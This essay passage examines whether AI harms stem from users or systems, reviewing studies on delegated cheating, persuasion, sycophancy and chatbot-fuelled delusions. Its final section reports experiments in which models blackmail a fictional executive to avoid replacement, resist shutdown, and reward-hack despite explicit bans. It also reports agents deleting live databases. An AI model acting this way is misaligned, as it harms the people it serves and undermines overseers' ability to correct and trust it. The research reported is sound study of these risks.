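| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote rules for the machine | about 75% |
| Chose examples for it to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | about 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, those in the machine groups could choose whether to use the machine. About half did, and their rates of honesty were almost the same.

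The machine in these two studies was a short program, not a language model. When someone turned the dial towards profit, the program changed the numbers until they reached the total that the setting called for. The percentages therefore measure what people asked for, which supports the extension view. But people were randomly assigned to the groups, so the difference between 75% and 15% must come from the way they gave instructions. This is better evidence than Latour's gunman that a tool can change what its user does. It also counts against the narrow claim that only the user matters, because the dial's designer contributed to the cheating.

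The 15% honesty rate for the dial doesn't mean that the other 85% of people all set out to cheat. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. Someone who filled in the rules at random would almost never have counted as honest. The main findings still held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers people reported instead of these categories, so the effect is real.

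Köbis and colleagues then turned to language models. They had 390 people write instructions in ordinary words for a human agent and for a machine. By their own account, people asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, and they did not ask for significantly more from machines than from humans. The researchers gave the instructions to GPT-4 and to 975 other people, who earned more if they followed them. They later repeated the experiment with a game about tax, in which undeclared income reduced a donation to the Red Cross, and tried three more language models. The human and machine agents differed mainly in how they responded to requests for full cheating. People carried out about 25 to 40% of these requests across the two games, while the models carried out about 95% in the die game and about 60% in the tax game.

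When the instructions asked for honesty, both people and models almost always complied. The models' behaviour followed the request, as the extension view predicts. In the die game, a reminder that dishonesty is unfair had little effect on three of the four models. An explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the user's message, worked best. All four models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

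Many of the human agents refused to cheat even though refusing cost them money, presumably because they thought about what they were doing. The models did more harm because they were more obedient. This is a difficulty for anyone who finds it reassuring that AI is a tool, since a system that only does what people ask may be more dangerous, when they mean to do harm, than one with some judgement of its own.

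### The school in Minab

In all these experiments, somebody chose to cheat. It is much less clear what anyone chose when an American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran, during the war that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. American forces were using Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports on a map, identifies possible targets and helps officers match them with weapons. Newsweek reported in November, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that Maven had helped the forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

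Press reports citing American officials attribute the deaths to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, from September. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

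Much remains unknown, including whether Maven suggested the school as a target, whether the software or an officer could have detected that the information was old, and how long anyone spent checking it. If an analyst had entered an old record and an officer had approved the strike without looking further, the same thing could have happened with a paper map. If the software had ranked the building as a good target based on its own analysis of the images, the mistake would have been partly the software's, though neither case requires a system with aims of its own.

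Amodei's point that a human decides is important for responsibility, but it doesn't show that the danger lay only in that person's decision. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Many officers work at the same time, so they may have spent much longer on each target, but a system that produces targets this fast puts pressure on the people who check them. Relying too much on AI is a fault in how people use it, and the system's speed may have encouraged that reliance. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, Minab is weak evidence for either view.

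### Counting the causes

The largest attempt to sort the possible harms from AI is the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists and, where the description allowed, recorded who or what causes each one and whether the outcome is intended. The split was nearly even, with slightly more risks attributed to AI than to people.

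Other researchers have counted reports of actual harm. In the AI Incident Database, 988 incidents have been coded automatically under the same scheme. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combines three databases into a set of 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. It then selects 1,901 involving companies that file reports with the American stock market regulator, to compare the incidents with the companies' warnings to investors.

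| Collection | What it counts | How the entries divide |
|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues | Risks that somebody has listed | AI 42%, human 38%, other 21%; intentional 35%, unintentional 35% |
| AI Incident Database, 988 incidents | Reported incidents | AI 71%, human 28%; intentional 42%, unintentional 57% |
| Allmendinger and colleagues, all 9,001 | Reported incidents | Misuse and malicious actors 43%, AI system safety 13% |
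| Allmendinger and colleagues, 1,901 of them | Incidents involving companies that file with the regulator | Misuse and malicious actors 8%, AI system safety 30% |

The Repository counts risks that people have written about, so its 42% figure does not show that AI causes 42% of the harm. A danger that appears in twenty lists can produce twenty entries even if it never harms anyone, while a common fraud that rarely appears in the lists produces few. Slattery and colleagues say that they could not record how likely or severe the risks are.

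Counts of incidents avoid that problem, but the coder must first decide what to call the cause of each one. According to the AI Incident Database, the cause is AI when the harm arises from the system's own decisions or actions, "such as generating harmful content". It is human when the harm arises from things like poor training data, malicious design or improper use. Grok's pictures fit both descriptions, as does an abusive chatbot whose developers trained it on abusive text. Someone who holds the extension view could code every incident as human, and Harari might code many of them as AI, without either getting a fact wrong.

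The label "AI" reveals little about human involvement in the 988 incidents. The coding program marked 416 of them as intentional but gave only 289 a main cause other than AI, so it must have labeled at least 127 as both intentional and caused by AI. The machine need not have meant harm in these cases, since the definition of "intentional" covers systems that somebody programmed to deceive. The category for mixed or unclear causes would suit many incidents better, but the program used it only eight times. Slattery and colleagues used their equivalent category for about a fifth of the risks and acknowledge that many risks arise from people and AI together.

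Even professional investigators disagree about who was involved in an incident. When hackers exploited one of Meta's AI systems, the AI Incident Database listed them as deployers of the system alongside Meta, but Allmendinger and colleagues applied a legal definition and used their own classification instead. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) accept in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. They think it can be useful for a database to hold several classifications, since one may describe why something went wrong and another may describe the harm it did.

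Better coding of incidents would not remove this difficulty. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts classified ten incidents and then agreed on an answer for each. All eight language models tested matched those answers on questions of cause at least as well as the experts had matched each other. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small, and agreement shows only that the coders applied a definition in the same way. If the definition counts everything a program produces as caused by the program, every coder will name AI as the cause of a picture that a user requested.

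The results also depend on which incidents are counted. In the last two rows of the table, the share of misuse falls from 43% to 8% although the coding is the same. One reason is that reports of misuse often name no company, and Allmendinger and colleagues could identify none in 1,706 of the 3,828 cases. Databases also depend heavily on the press, which covers some harms much more than others. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that a database built from news articles may split one event into several entries when new articles appear months later. Conversely, Allmendinger and colleagues count an ongoing episode as one incident, so Grok's millions of images could count the same as one car crash.

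The counts still show that deliberate misuse makes up a large and probably growing part of the harm that people report. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that the share of incidents attributed to humans rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while reports involving image, video and voice generators increased sharply. Even a debatable definition can reveal a trend if it is applied consistently, although a change in what journalists cover could produce the same trend. The Initiative also codes about half of the incidents as intentional. Careless users may have caused some of the rest, but the totals don't show how many.

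A counterfactual test is a better way to find out why a particular harm happened. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), Wang, Alam and colleagues ran such tests on 96 reported incidents involving AI agents. One of their checks shows the risk of relying on headlines. A news story said that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

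In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of another company, SaaStr, although the user had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. According to the incident report, this happened because the agent's development work and the live site shared a database. Wang and colleagues recreated the situation offline in two versions, one where the program's tests used the live database and one where they used a temporary database. Current models wiped the live data in about half of their runs in the first version and in none of 15 runs in the second. Across all the incidents they recreated, five models repeated the reported mistake in 18 to 33% of runs, but in at most 1% when the researchers had removed the supposed cause.

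Of the 72 incidents that caused real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker. In these, the agent did its assigned job but missed an ordinary hazard. This is almost the reverse of the pattern in the larger databases, where misuse is the biggest category, because Wang and colleagues looked only at agents that had taken harmful actions. Nobody asked for these harms, so they count against the narrow claim. But they don't suggest that the agents were pursuing some other goal. Most seem to have failed to foresee what their actions would do, as a careless employee might. Repeating the rule didn't prevent most of the harm, but a warning that named the hazard and its consequence, such as that the tests would delete the live database, reduced it for all five models. With that warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did harm in only 2% of runs.

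## How AI changes the people who talk to it

People whose opinions shift during a conversation with a chatbot may never notice, whereas the owner of a database soon finds out if an agent deletes it. It can also be hard to tell whether anyone intended the change in opinion. Sometimes a person instructs a model to persuade others, and sometimes the influence is an unintended result of how developers trained the model. People can also rely on a model so heavily in their thinking that they adopt its mistakes.

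### Persuasion on request

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far on political persuasion by chatbots, with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models instructed to argue for that opinion, and then rated it again. The opinions covered 707 issues. The researchers measured the effect as the difference between these participants' average final rating and that of a control group, which had no persuasive conversation.

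The conversations with AI lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved opinions by 9.4 points. In one experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4o remained a month later.

Telling a model to give facts and evidence made it more persuasive than any other instruction did. This moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Hackenburg and colleagues also used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 versions of each reply and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of GPT-4o.

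Giving the models details about the participant added only about 0.4 points to their persuasive effect, although many people fear that AI will persuade by exploiting personal information. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start.

The most persuasive methods worked mostly by packing more checkable claims into the conversation, and those claims were less often true. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it produced slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. The falsehoods therefore seem to be a by-product of making so many claims.

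These results fit both views. The models argued for whatever the researchers chose, as the extension view predicts, but the other view also allows for models that follow instructions. The false claims are slight evidence against the idea that only the operator's request matters, because the researchers asked for high-quality facts. But a model can get facts wrong without pursuing some other goal.

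In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared newer models with 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. The researchers also tested a version of the AI that had to write as briefly and slowly as the debaters did.

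| Persuader | Words per message | Time per reply | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 8.3 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 9.7 points |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 seconds | about 9.7 points |
| AI without limits | 294 | under 1 second | about 13.9 points |

The AI's advantage disappeared when it had to work at a human pace. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without limits and about 12 with them, and the number of claims also predicted how persuasive the human groups were. So the AI seems to have persuaded people much as a debater does, but with far more material. Participants' sense that a partner had lied or made things up was also almost unrelated to how much of what the partner wrote was inaccurate.

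The shifts mostly faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. In a separate experiment, the AI persuaded people to give about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than professional fundraisers did, but this difference had also disappeared about four and a half months later. Nobody yet knows whether talking to a chatbot every day would make such effects last.

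### How training on approval produces flattery

In earlier experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's March 2025 version moved opinions 3.5 points more than its August 2024 version, while its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. Researchers believe the two versions are the same size, so the difference presumably comes from OpenAI's further training. The gain in persuasiveness was probably unintended, since OpenAI had no obvious reason to want a chatbot that was better at changing minds about British politics.

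*Sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the person it talks to, can arise from training in a similar way. Developers want answers that people find helpful, and people's approval is the easiest sign of that to collect. The process has three steps:

1. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Users provide similar judgements when they click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.
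2. A second model learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score *r*. In the usual method, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))). Suppose that people choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. The flattering answer then scores log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, more than the other.
3. During reinforcement learning, developers usually subtract a penalty from the score, with some weight *λ*, for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour. Training that fully maximises the result multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by exp(0.41/*λ*).

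If *λ* is 0.1, the odds grow about 58-fold, so a model that used to flatter half the time would flatter 98% of the time. These numbers are only an illustration, and real training usually stops before this point. But they show how a mild preference among raters can lead a model to flatter almost every time, even if no rater wanted that.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later, after users complained that ChatGPT was praising bad ideas and agreeing with almost anything. In its explanation the following week, the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some of its testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its automatic tests and a trial with a small number of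 users looked good.

This was close to a counterfactual test, though not a clean one, since OpenAI altered several things at once. People's requests can hardly have changed much over a weekend, but the model's answers changed when the reward used in training did. That makes this one of the few findings on influence that help distinguish between the two views.

Users' clicks trained the model, so a defender of the extension view could argue that it gave people what they wanted, which is partly true of users as a group. But someone who asks whether a business plan will work has not asked for praise, and the clicks that trained the model to give it came mostly from other people. The model together with its training also counts as an agent here under Kenton and colleagues' definition, since the same training would have produced a blunt model if users had rewarded bluntness.

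### What flattery does to judgement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common such flattery is and what it does to people. They first gave 11 models requests for advice and descriptions of things users had done or planned to do. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers took 2,000 of the requests from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel, and chose only cases in which the forum had decided against the person asking. The models took the user's side in 51% of these. All 11 models now have successors, which may behave differently.

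In the most realistic of three experiments by Cheng and colleagues, 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half talked to a sycophantic model, set up to endorse users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did, and the rest talked to a non-sycophantic one. On a scale from 1 to 7, the sycophantic group rated themselves about one point more in the right than the other group did, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The researchers also analysed messages that participants wrote to the other person in a conflict. Three quarters of the non-sycophantic group apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of the sycophantic group.

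The sycophantic answers probably did this partly by mentioning the other person and that person's point of view less often. Participants nevertheless rated these answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. These ratings matter for the training process described above because developers train models on this kind of approval.

In one experiment, researchers told some participants that a person had written the replies they received and told others that an AI had, though an AI had written all of them. Participants trusted the writer more when they thought it was a person, but the flattery changed their judgement by about the same amount in both groups. This effect therefore fits both views of AI, since a flattering friend could do the same damage.

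The experiments compared a model that approved of what people had done with one that disapproved, without a neutral model, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more contrite. They also measured only what people intended just after the conversation, not whether anyone later apologised.

### Slanted suggestions and summaries

Writing assistants can influence people less visibly than a chatbot that praises them, by suggesting how to finish a sentence. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, asked people to write about social issues with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Across two experiments with 2,582 participants, their opinions moved towards the assistant's position, both in what they wrote and in a survey afterwards. Most participants did not notice the slant.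 The issues included whether to abolish the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

Warning people about the autocomplete's slant, before or after they wrote, did not help. Williams-Ceci says in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that this surprised the researchers. Warnings sometimes work better when the AI argues openly. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about a false belief they held on economic policy. The conversations corrected the belief less when participants had read that the model was biased against their own party, though only by 28%. Someone arguing with a chatbot can see which position it is defending, whereas someone who accepts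 an autocomplete suggestion has partly written the sentence themselves and may find it harder to disown.

The researchers chose the slant in these experiments, so the results show how a biased assistant affects its user but not how it became biased. A company could introduce a slant deliberately, and then someone would have intended the influence even if the user never asked for it. But a slant can also arise without anybody choosing it. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about a general strike in Seattle in 1919 and student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia's summaries, and others read summaries that GPT-4o wrote with no instruction to take a side. All the summaries were factually accurate. The participants then gave their opinions on related questions, such as when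 strikes are appropriate, which the researchers scored from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average was 3.47 after Wikipedia's summaries, 3.57 after GPT-4o's, and 3.67 when the researchers had told GPT-4o to write from a liberal point of view.

That difference is small, and a comparison with Wikipedia can't show how far either text is from neutral. But someone who only asks what happened in 1919 may come away with slightly different politics depending on which source they use. Chatbots may affect consumers in much the same way. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the review itself, because the summaries were more positive.

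Such results show that AI's dangers do not lie only in what its user asks for. They do not help decide whether AI thinks for itself, because a school textbook can also have a slant its authors never noticed.

### Leaning on a model to think

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants saw 12 faces at a time and judged whether they looked more sad or more happy overall. Participants then saw the answer of a biased AI program and could change their own. They changed it in 33% of the trials where the program disagreed with them, and in 0.3% of those where it agreed. Working with the program made their own judgements more biased, although they had not set out to let it decide for them. Many users do set out to do something close to that.

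In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Some people could use a chatbot, and the researchers secretly controlled whether its answers were right. People with the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even when it had misled them.

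The extension view can explain these findings fairly well. The participants could have worked out the answers themselves, and anyone who copies a wrong answer without checking is using the tool badly. But participants in Shaw and Nave's experiment made more mistakes with a faulty chatbot than they would have made alone, so the tool contributed to the harm. Telling people to be careful may not be enough if fluent, confident answers discourage them from checking.

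It is much less clear whether relying on AI makes people worse at thinking in the long run. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cognition-Induced Risks in Agentic AI Systems*, discuss "human cognitive degradation" and cite a study of 670 people in which daily users of language models did less independent thinking. Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Education Beyond Learning Outcomes*, report that people who depend heavily on AI do worse on tests of critical thinking.

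These are correlations, so they do not show that AI caused the difference. People who dislike hard thinking may use AI more. Favero and colleagues note that students with low confidence are more likely to turn to AI, which could produce the same pattern. To find out whether AI is the cause, researchers would need to randomly assign people to use AI or avoid it for months, then test them all without it. The results would probably also depend on how the AI is designed, since Favero and colleagues report that AI tutors that make students reason for themselves can greatly improve learning.

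### Delusions formed with a chatbot

Clark and Chalmers counted Otto's notebook as part of his mind partly because he automatically trusted what it contained. Because of that trust, if someone wrote a false address in the notebook, Otto would believe it and go to the wrong street. A chatbot that becomes part of someone's thinking in this way can do more harm than the notebook, because it adds new ideas and responds to the user's.

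The philosopher Lucy Osler has used this idea to explain cases in which people develop or deepen delusions while talking to chatbots. In her phrase, people can come to hallucinate *with* AI. According to the review *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Osler argues that we should pay less attention to individual false statements by AI and more to how users build them into their picture of reality. The review adds that chatbots offer things the brain does not, such as endless patience and an immediate, flattering story about what the user's experiences mean.

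One of Osler's examples is Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend. When he told it that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. On Osler's account, Chail and the chatbot developed his delusion together. He supplied an idea, the chatbot affirmed it and added to it, and the reply seemed to him like another person's confirmation. He could then return with a stronger version of the idea.

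If this account is right, AI can extend someone's mind and also harm it. The extension view's first claim, that AI carries on human thinking, would then be true. But that would not mean the danger lay only in what the user did, just as it would not if a drug had changed how he thought. There may be no simple answer to whether AI did something to Chail or he did it to himself, because both were part of the process that produced the delusion.

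The evidence that chatbots cause delusions is still thin. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on "AI psychosis", six of which were conceptual. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient who used a chatbot to make sense of a psychedelic experience. The chatbot treated his symptoms as part of a spiritual awakening, but drugs had contributed to his mania, so the case can't show how he would have fared without the chatbot. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that a user's existing vulnerability interacts with the chatbot's sycophancy and false answers, but they call this mechanism provisional. Some families have sued chatbot companies over related harms, but lawsuits and press reports can't show how often such harms occur.

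The seventh article in the scoping review, by Yeung and colleagues, provides a better test of the chatbot's contribution. They gave several chatbots the same scripted messages from imaginary users whose thoughts became increasingly delusional. Some chatbots reinforced the delusions much more than others, especially when the user only hinted at them. Because the messages were the same, the differences came from the systems. The users were imaginary, so the study can't show whether a real patient would have become worse.

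Many people who are attached to a chatbot know perfectly well what they are talking to, as Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) point out in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, so it would be a mistake to treat them all as deluded. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026, an estimated 800,000 users were affected, and many protested. Bye and Kuhlmann object that critics treated the protests as a symptom instead of asking what those users had lost.

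### Comparison with books and advertising

A defender of the extension view may object that people have always changed each other through words, and that we don't treat the influence of a pamphlet or a search engine as evidence that it has a mind. Books have started religions, and companies pay for advertising because it works. Earlier computer systems could influence people too. Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, tested whether the single answer given by a search engine or voice assistant could shift people's opinions of two candidates for prime minister of Australia. They also describe a 2015 report in which biased search results shifted voting preferences.

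The objection is right about many of the effects on readers. People, like machines, are more persuasive when they make more claims, and flattery affects readers in the same way whoever they think wrote it. AI labels also make little difference, as the title of *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* indicates. Delusions about technology are older than chatbots. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* describes patients who believed that social media or their phones were reading their thoughts.

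Unlike a book, a chatbot replies to what a particular person has just written. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. That gap may overstate the effect of replying to the person, because a conversation also contains more words and claims, and personal details added little. Replying to the person probably matters more for delusions, because a chatbot can take up someone's private suspicion and develop it for hours.

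A friend can do that too, but a friend decides what to say and can become worried. A book or an advertisement doesn't respond to its reader, but people wrote and approved it. When a chatbot encouraged Chail, no one had chosen those words for him or knew that he had received them, neither the people who wrote the model's training texts nor the developers who trained it.

This makes harmful messages harder to stop. A publisher can read a book before printing it, and a regulator can ban an advertisement, but nobody can check all of a chatbot's replies to millions of people in advance. Developers have to test samples and hope they have chosen the right tests. For example, OpenAI's standard checks did not include a test for sycophancy before it released its sycophantic update in April 2025.

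## Experiments in which AI systems depart from their instructions

Researchers inside and outside the AI companies also test whether AI agents will do what their instructions forbid, a more dramatic behavior than flattery. The most informative of these experiments come close to a counterfactual test, though most change only the instruction or the situation, not the training.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

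When Anthropic released its Claude 4 models in May 2025, it described a test in which Claude Opus 4 read fictional emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often tried to blackmail the engineer. In June, Anthropic published a larger study in which AI agents harmed the company they worked for to pursue ends that their developers and users did not intend. Anthropic named this behavior *agentic misalignment*.

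Anthropic tested 16 models, including its own and others from OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to TechTalks' *Key lessons from Anthropic's 'agentic misalignment' study*. In the main scenario, a model handled a company's email, which revealed that an executive called Kyle was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. Nobody asked the model to threaten him, but the worst models blackmailed him in up to 96% of runs, according to the newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As. In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the call for help. DeepSeek-R1 let him die in 94% of runs, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 always accepted its replacement, according to a commentary by LawAI, a legal research group.

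Anthropic then varied the story so that the model faced either replacement or a new company strategy that conflicted with its assigned goal, but not both. Either was enough to make some models misbehave. When the story included neither, no model blackmailed anyone. Some models facing replacement misbehaved even without an assigned goal. An explicit ban on using personal information as leverage made blackmail less common but did not stop it.

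The blackmail therefore depended much more on the situation than on any request, and it sometimes continued despite a clear instruction against it. This is what we would expect if AI does things to people. But the researchers wrote the situation themselves, and they did not vary the reward, so the study can't show whether training made the models behave this way.

### The role-play objection

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Those projects produced exciting anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee who signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

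Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, think elaborate fictional scenarios may prompt models in a similar way. They point out that the blackmail researchers admit in their supplementary material that the story closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. A language model can play many parts, and one that plays a blackmailer in a story won't necessarily blackmail anyone outside it. On this reading, the study shows that models *can* produce blackmail but gives little evidence of how often they would do so at work.

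LawAI's commentary replies that the threat of replacement is still the best explanation of what the models did, even if we don't credit them with "true" intentions. This is reasonable, but role-play would explain the same pattern. A model that treats the emails as the opening of a thriller would blackmail the executive if it was threatened with replacement, and would have no reason to otherwise. Anthropic's control experiment therefore can't distinguish between the two explanations.

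Another result counts against the idea that the models were only playing along. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded in its written reasoning that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. If the model had been playing along, one would expect more blackmail in the runs it took to be tests. However, the researchers did not control what the model concluded, and written reasoning doesn't always show what caused the behaviour.

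It also makes no difference to a blackmailed executive whether the agent that sent the email was role-playing. But Summerfield and colleagues are right that the study can't show how common such behaviour is. They recommend proper control conditions, including less threatening scenarios. For example, if a model wavers when told to recommend one dessert and informed that another is better, its wavering over a command to shut down may only be a response to contradictory instructions.

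### The shutdown dispute

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested almost exactly that possibility in 2025. It asked models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a message saying that its next request for a problem would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The full study covered 13 models. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs, according to the philosopher David Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026).

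Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* proposed that ambiguous instructions could explain such results, a simpler explanation than the desire to survive that some readers saw in them. The user had told the model to finish all the problems, a shutdown would prevent that, and nobody had said which instruction took priority. The researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each of five versions of the task. They counted the model as complying only if it went straight ahead with the step that would shut it down, a stricter measure than Palisade's.

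| What the model was told | Runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| Finish the problems (no advance mention of a shutdown) | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and you must comply | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you after you are wiped | 100% |
| Shut down after handing in your answers | 100% |

If the model had been trying to survive, the fourth version should have produced the most resistance. The last version kept the shutdown but removed its conflict with the task, and again the model complied every time. The same clear instructions also produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each. Gemini's written reasoning supported the same conclusion. When it failed to comply, it usually mentioned the unfinished task. It also sometimes raised the possibility that getting past the shutdown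 was the real puzzle.

Palisade had also tried clearer wording, with less complete success. Thorstad reports that when Palisade asked models to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 2% in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When the instructions added that the model should allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. Telling it that the request "should take priority over literally any other instruction" reduced this to 2%. The DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's wordings in their own version of the test and also found that they worked less well than DeepMind's.

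The experiments settled most of the dispute. Palisade agrees that the models resisted largely to finish the task the user had given them, and says it never claimed that they had a drive to survive. For most of the models, then, the behaviour followed the instruction, as the extension view predicts. Grok 4 fits less well, because it continued after an instruction that most people would find clear. Thorstad replies that this is one model out of 13, on one task in which nobody could get hurt.

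DeepMind's researchers describe the results more as evidence of accidents, in which neither the user nor the model intends harm, than of misalignment. A commenter on their post objected that staying switched on helps with almost any task, so a model that works this out will resist shutdown unless something stops it, and nobody can add a special instruction for every such shortcut. Another participant answered that a model reasoning about its current task is different from one that has acquired a general habit of protecting itself. The experiment is evidence only of the first. Changing the wording of the instructions could not show whether training on longer tasks would lead to the second.

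### Cheating despite a ban

Clearer instructions have worked less well against cheating. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces a 2025 test by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gave an AI agent the same task with different additions to the instructions and counted how often it engaged in reward hacking.

| Addition to the instructions | Runs with reward hacking |
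|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| "Please do not cheat" | 80% |
| "Please do not reward hack" | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

All these figures are multiples of five, so each may come from as few as 20 runs, and the differences between them could be due to chance. But no wording brought cheating close to zero, whereas clear wording did bring resistance to shutdown close to zero. The task may have been too hard for the agent to do honestly, but then it could have said so. The result almost exactly matches the other view's prediction in the first row of the table, that harmful behaviour continues even when the user forbids it.

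Newer models still cheat, though less often in some tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. In its tests of hacking skill, models search for a hidden piece of text within set limits, and the institute counts any banned or out-of-bounds shortcut as cheating. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its 475 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, with 475 runs for each model, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. CyberScoop reports that when a user challenged them afterwards, models said that breaking the rules was wrong less than half the time. These answers are poor evidence of whether the limits affected the models while they worked, because models often misdescribe their own past behaviour.

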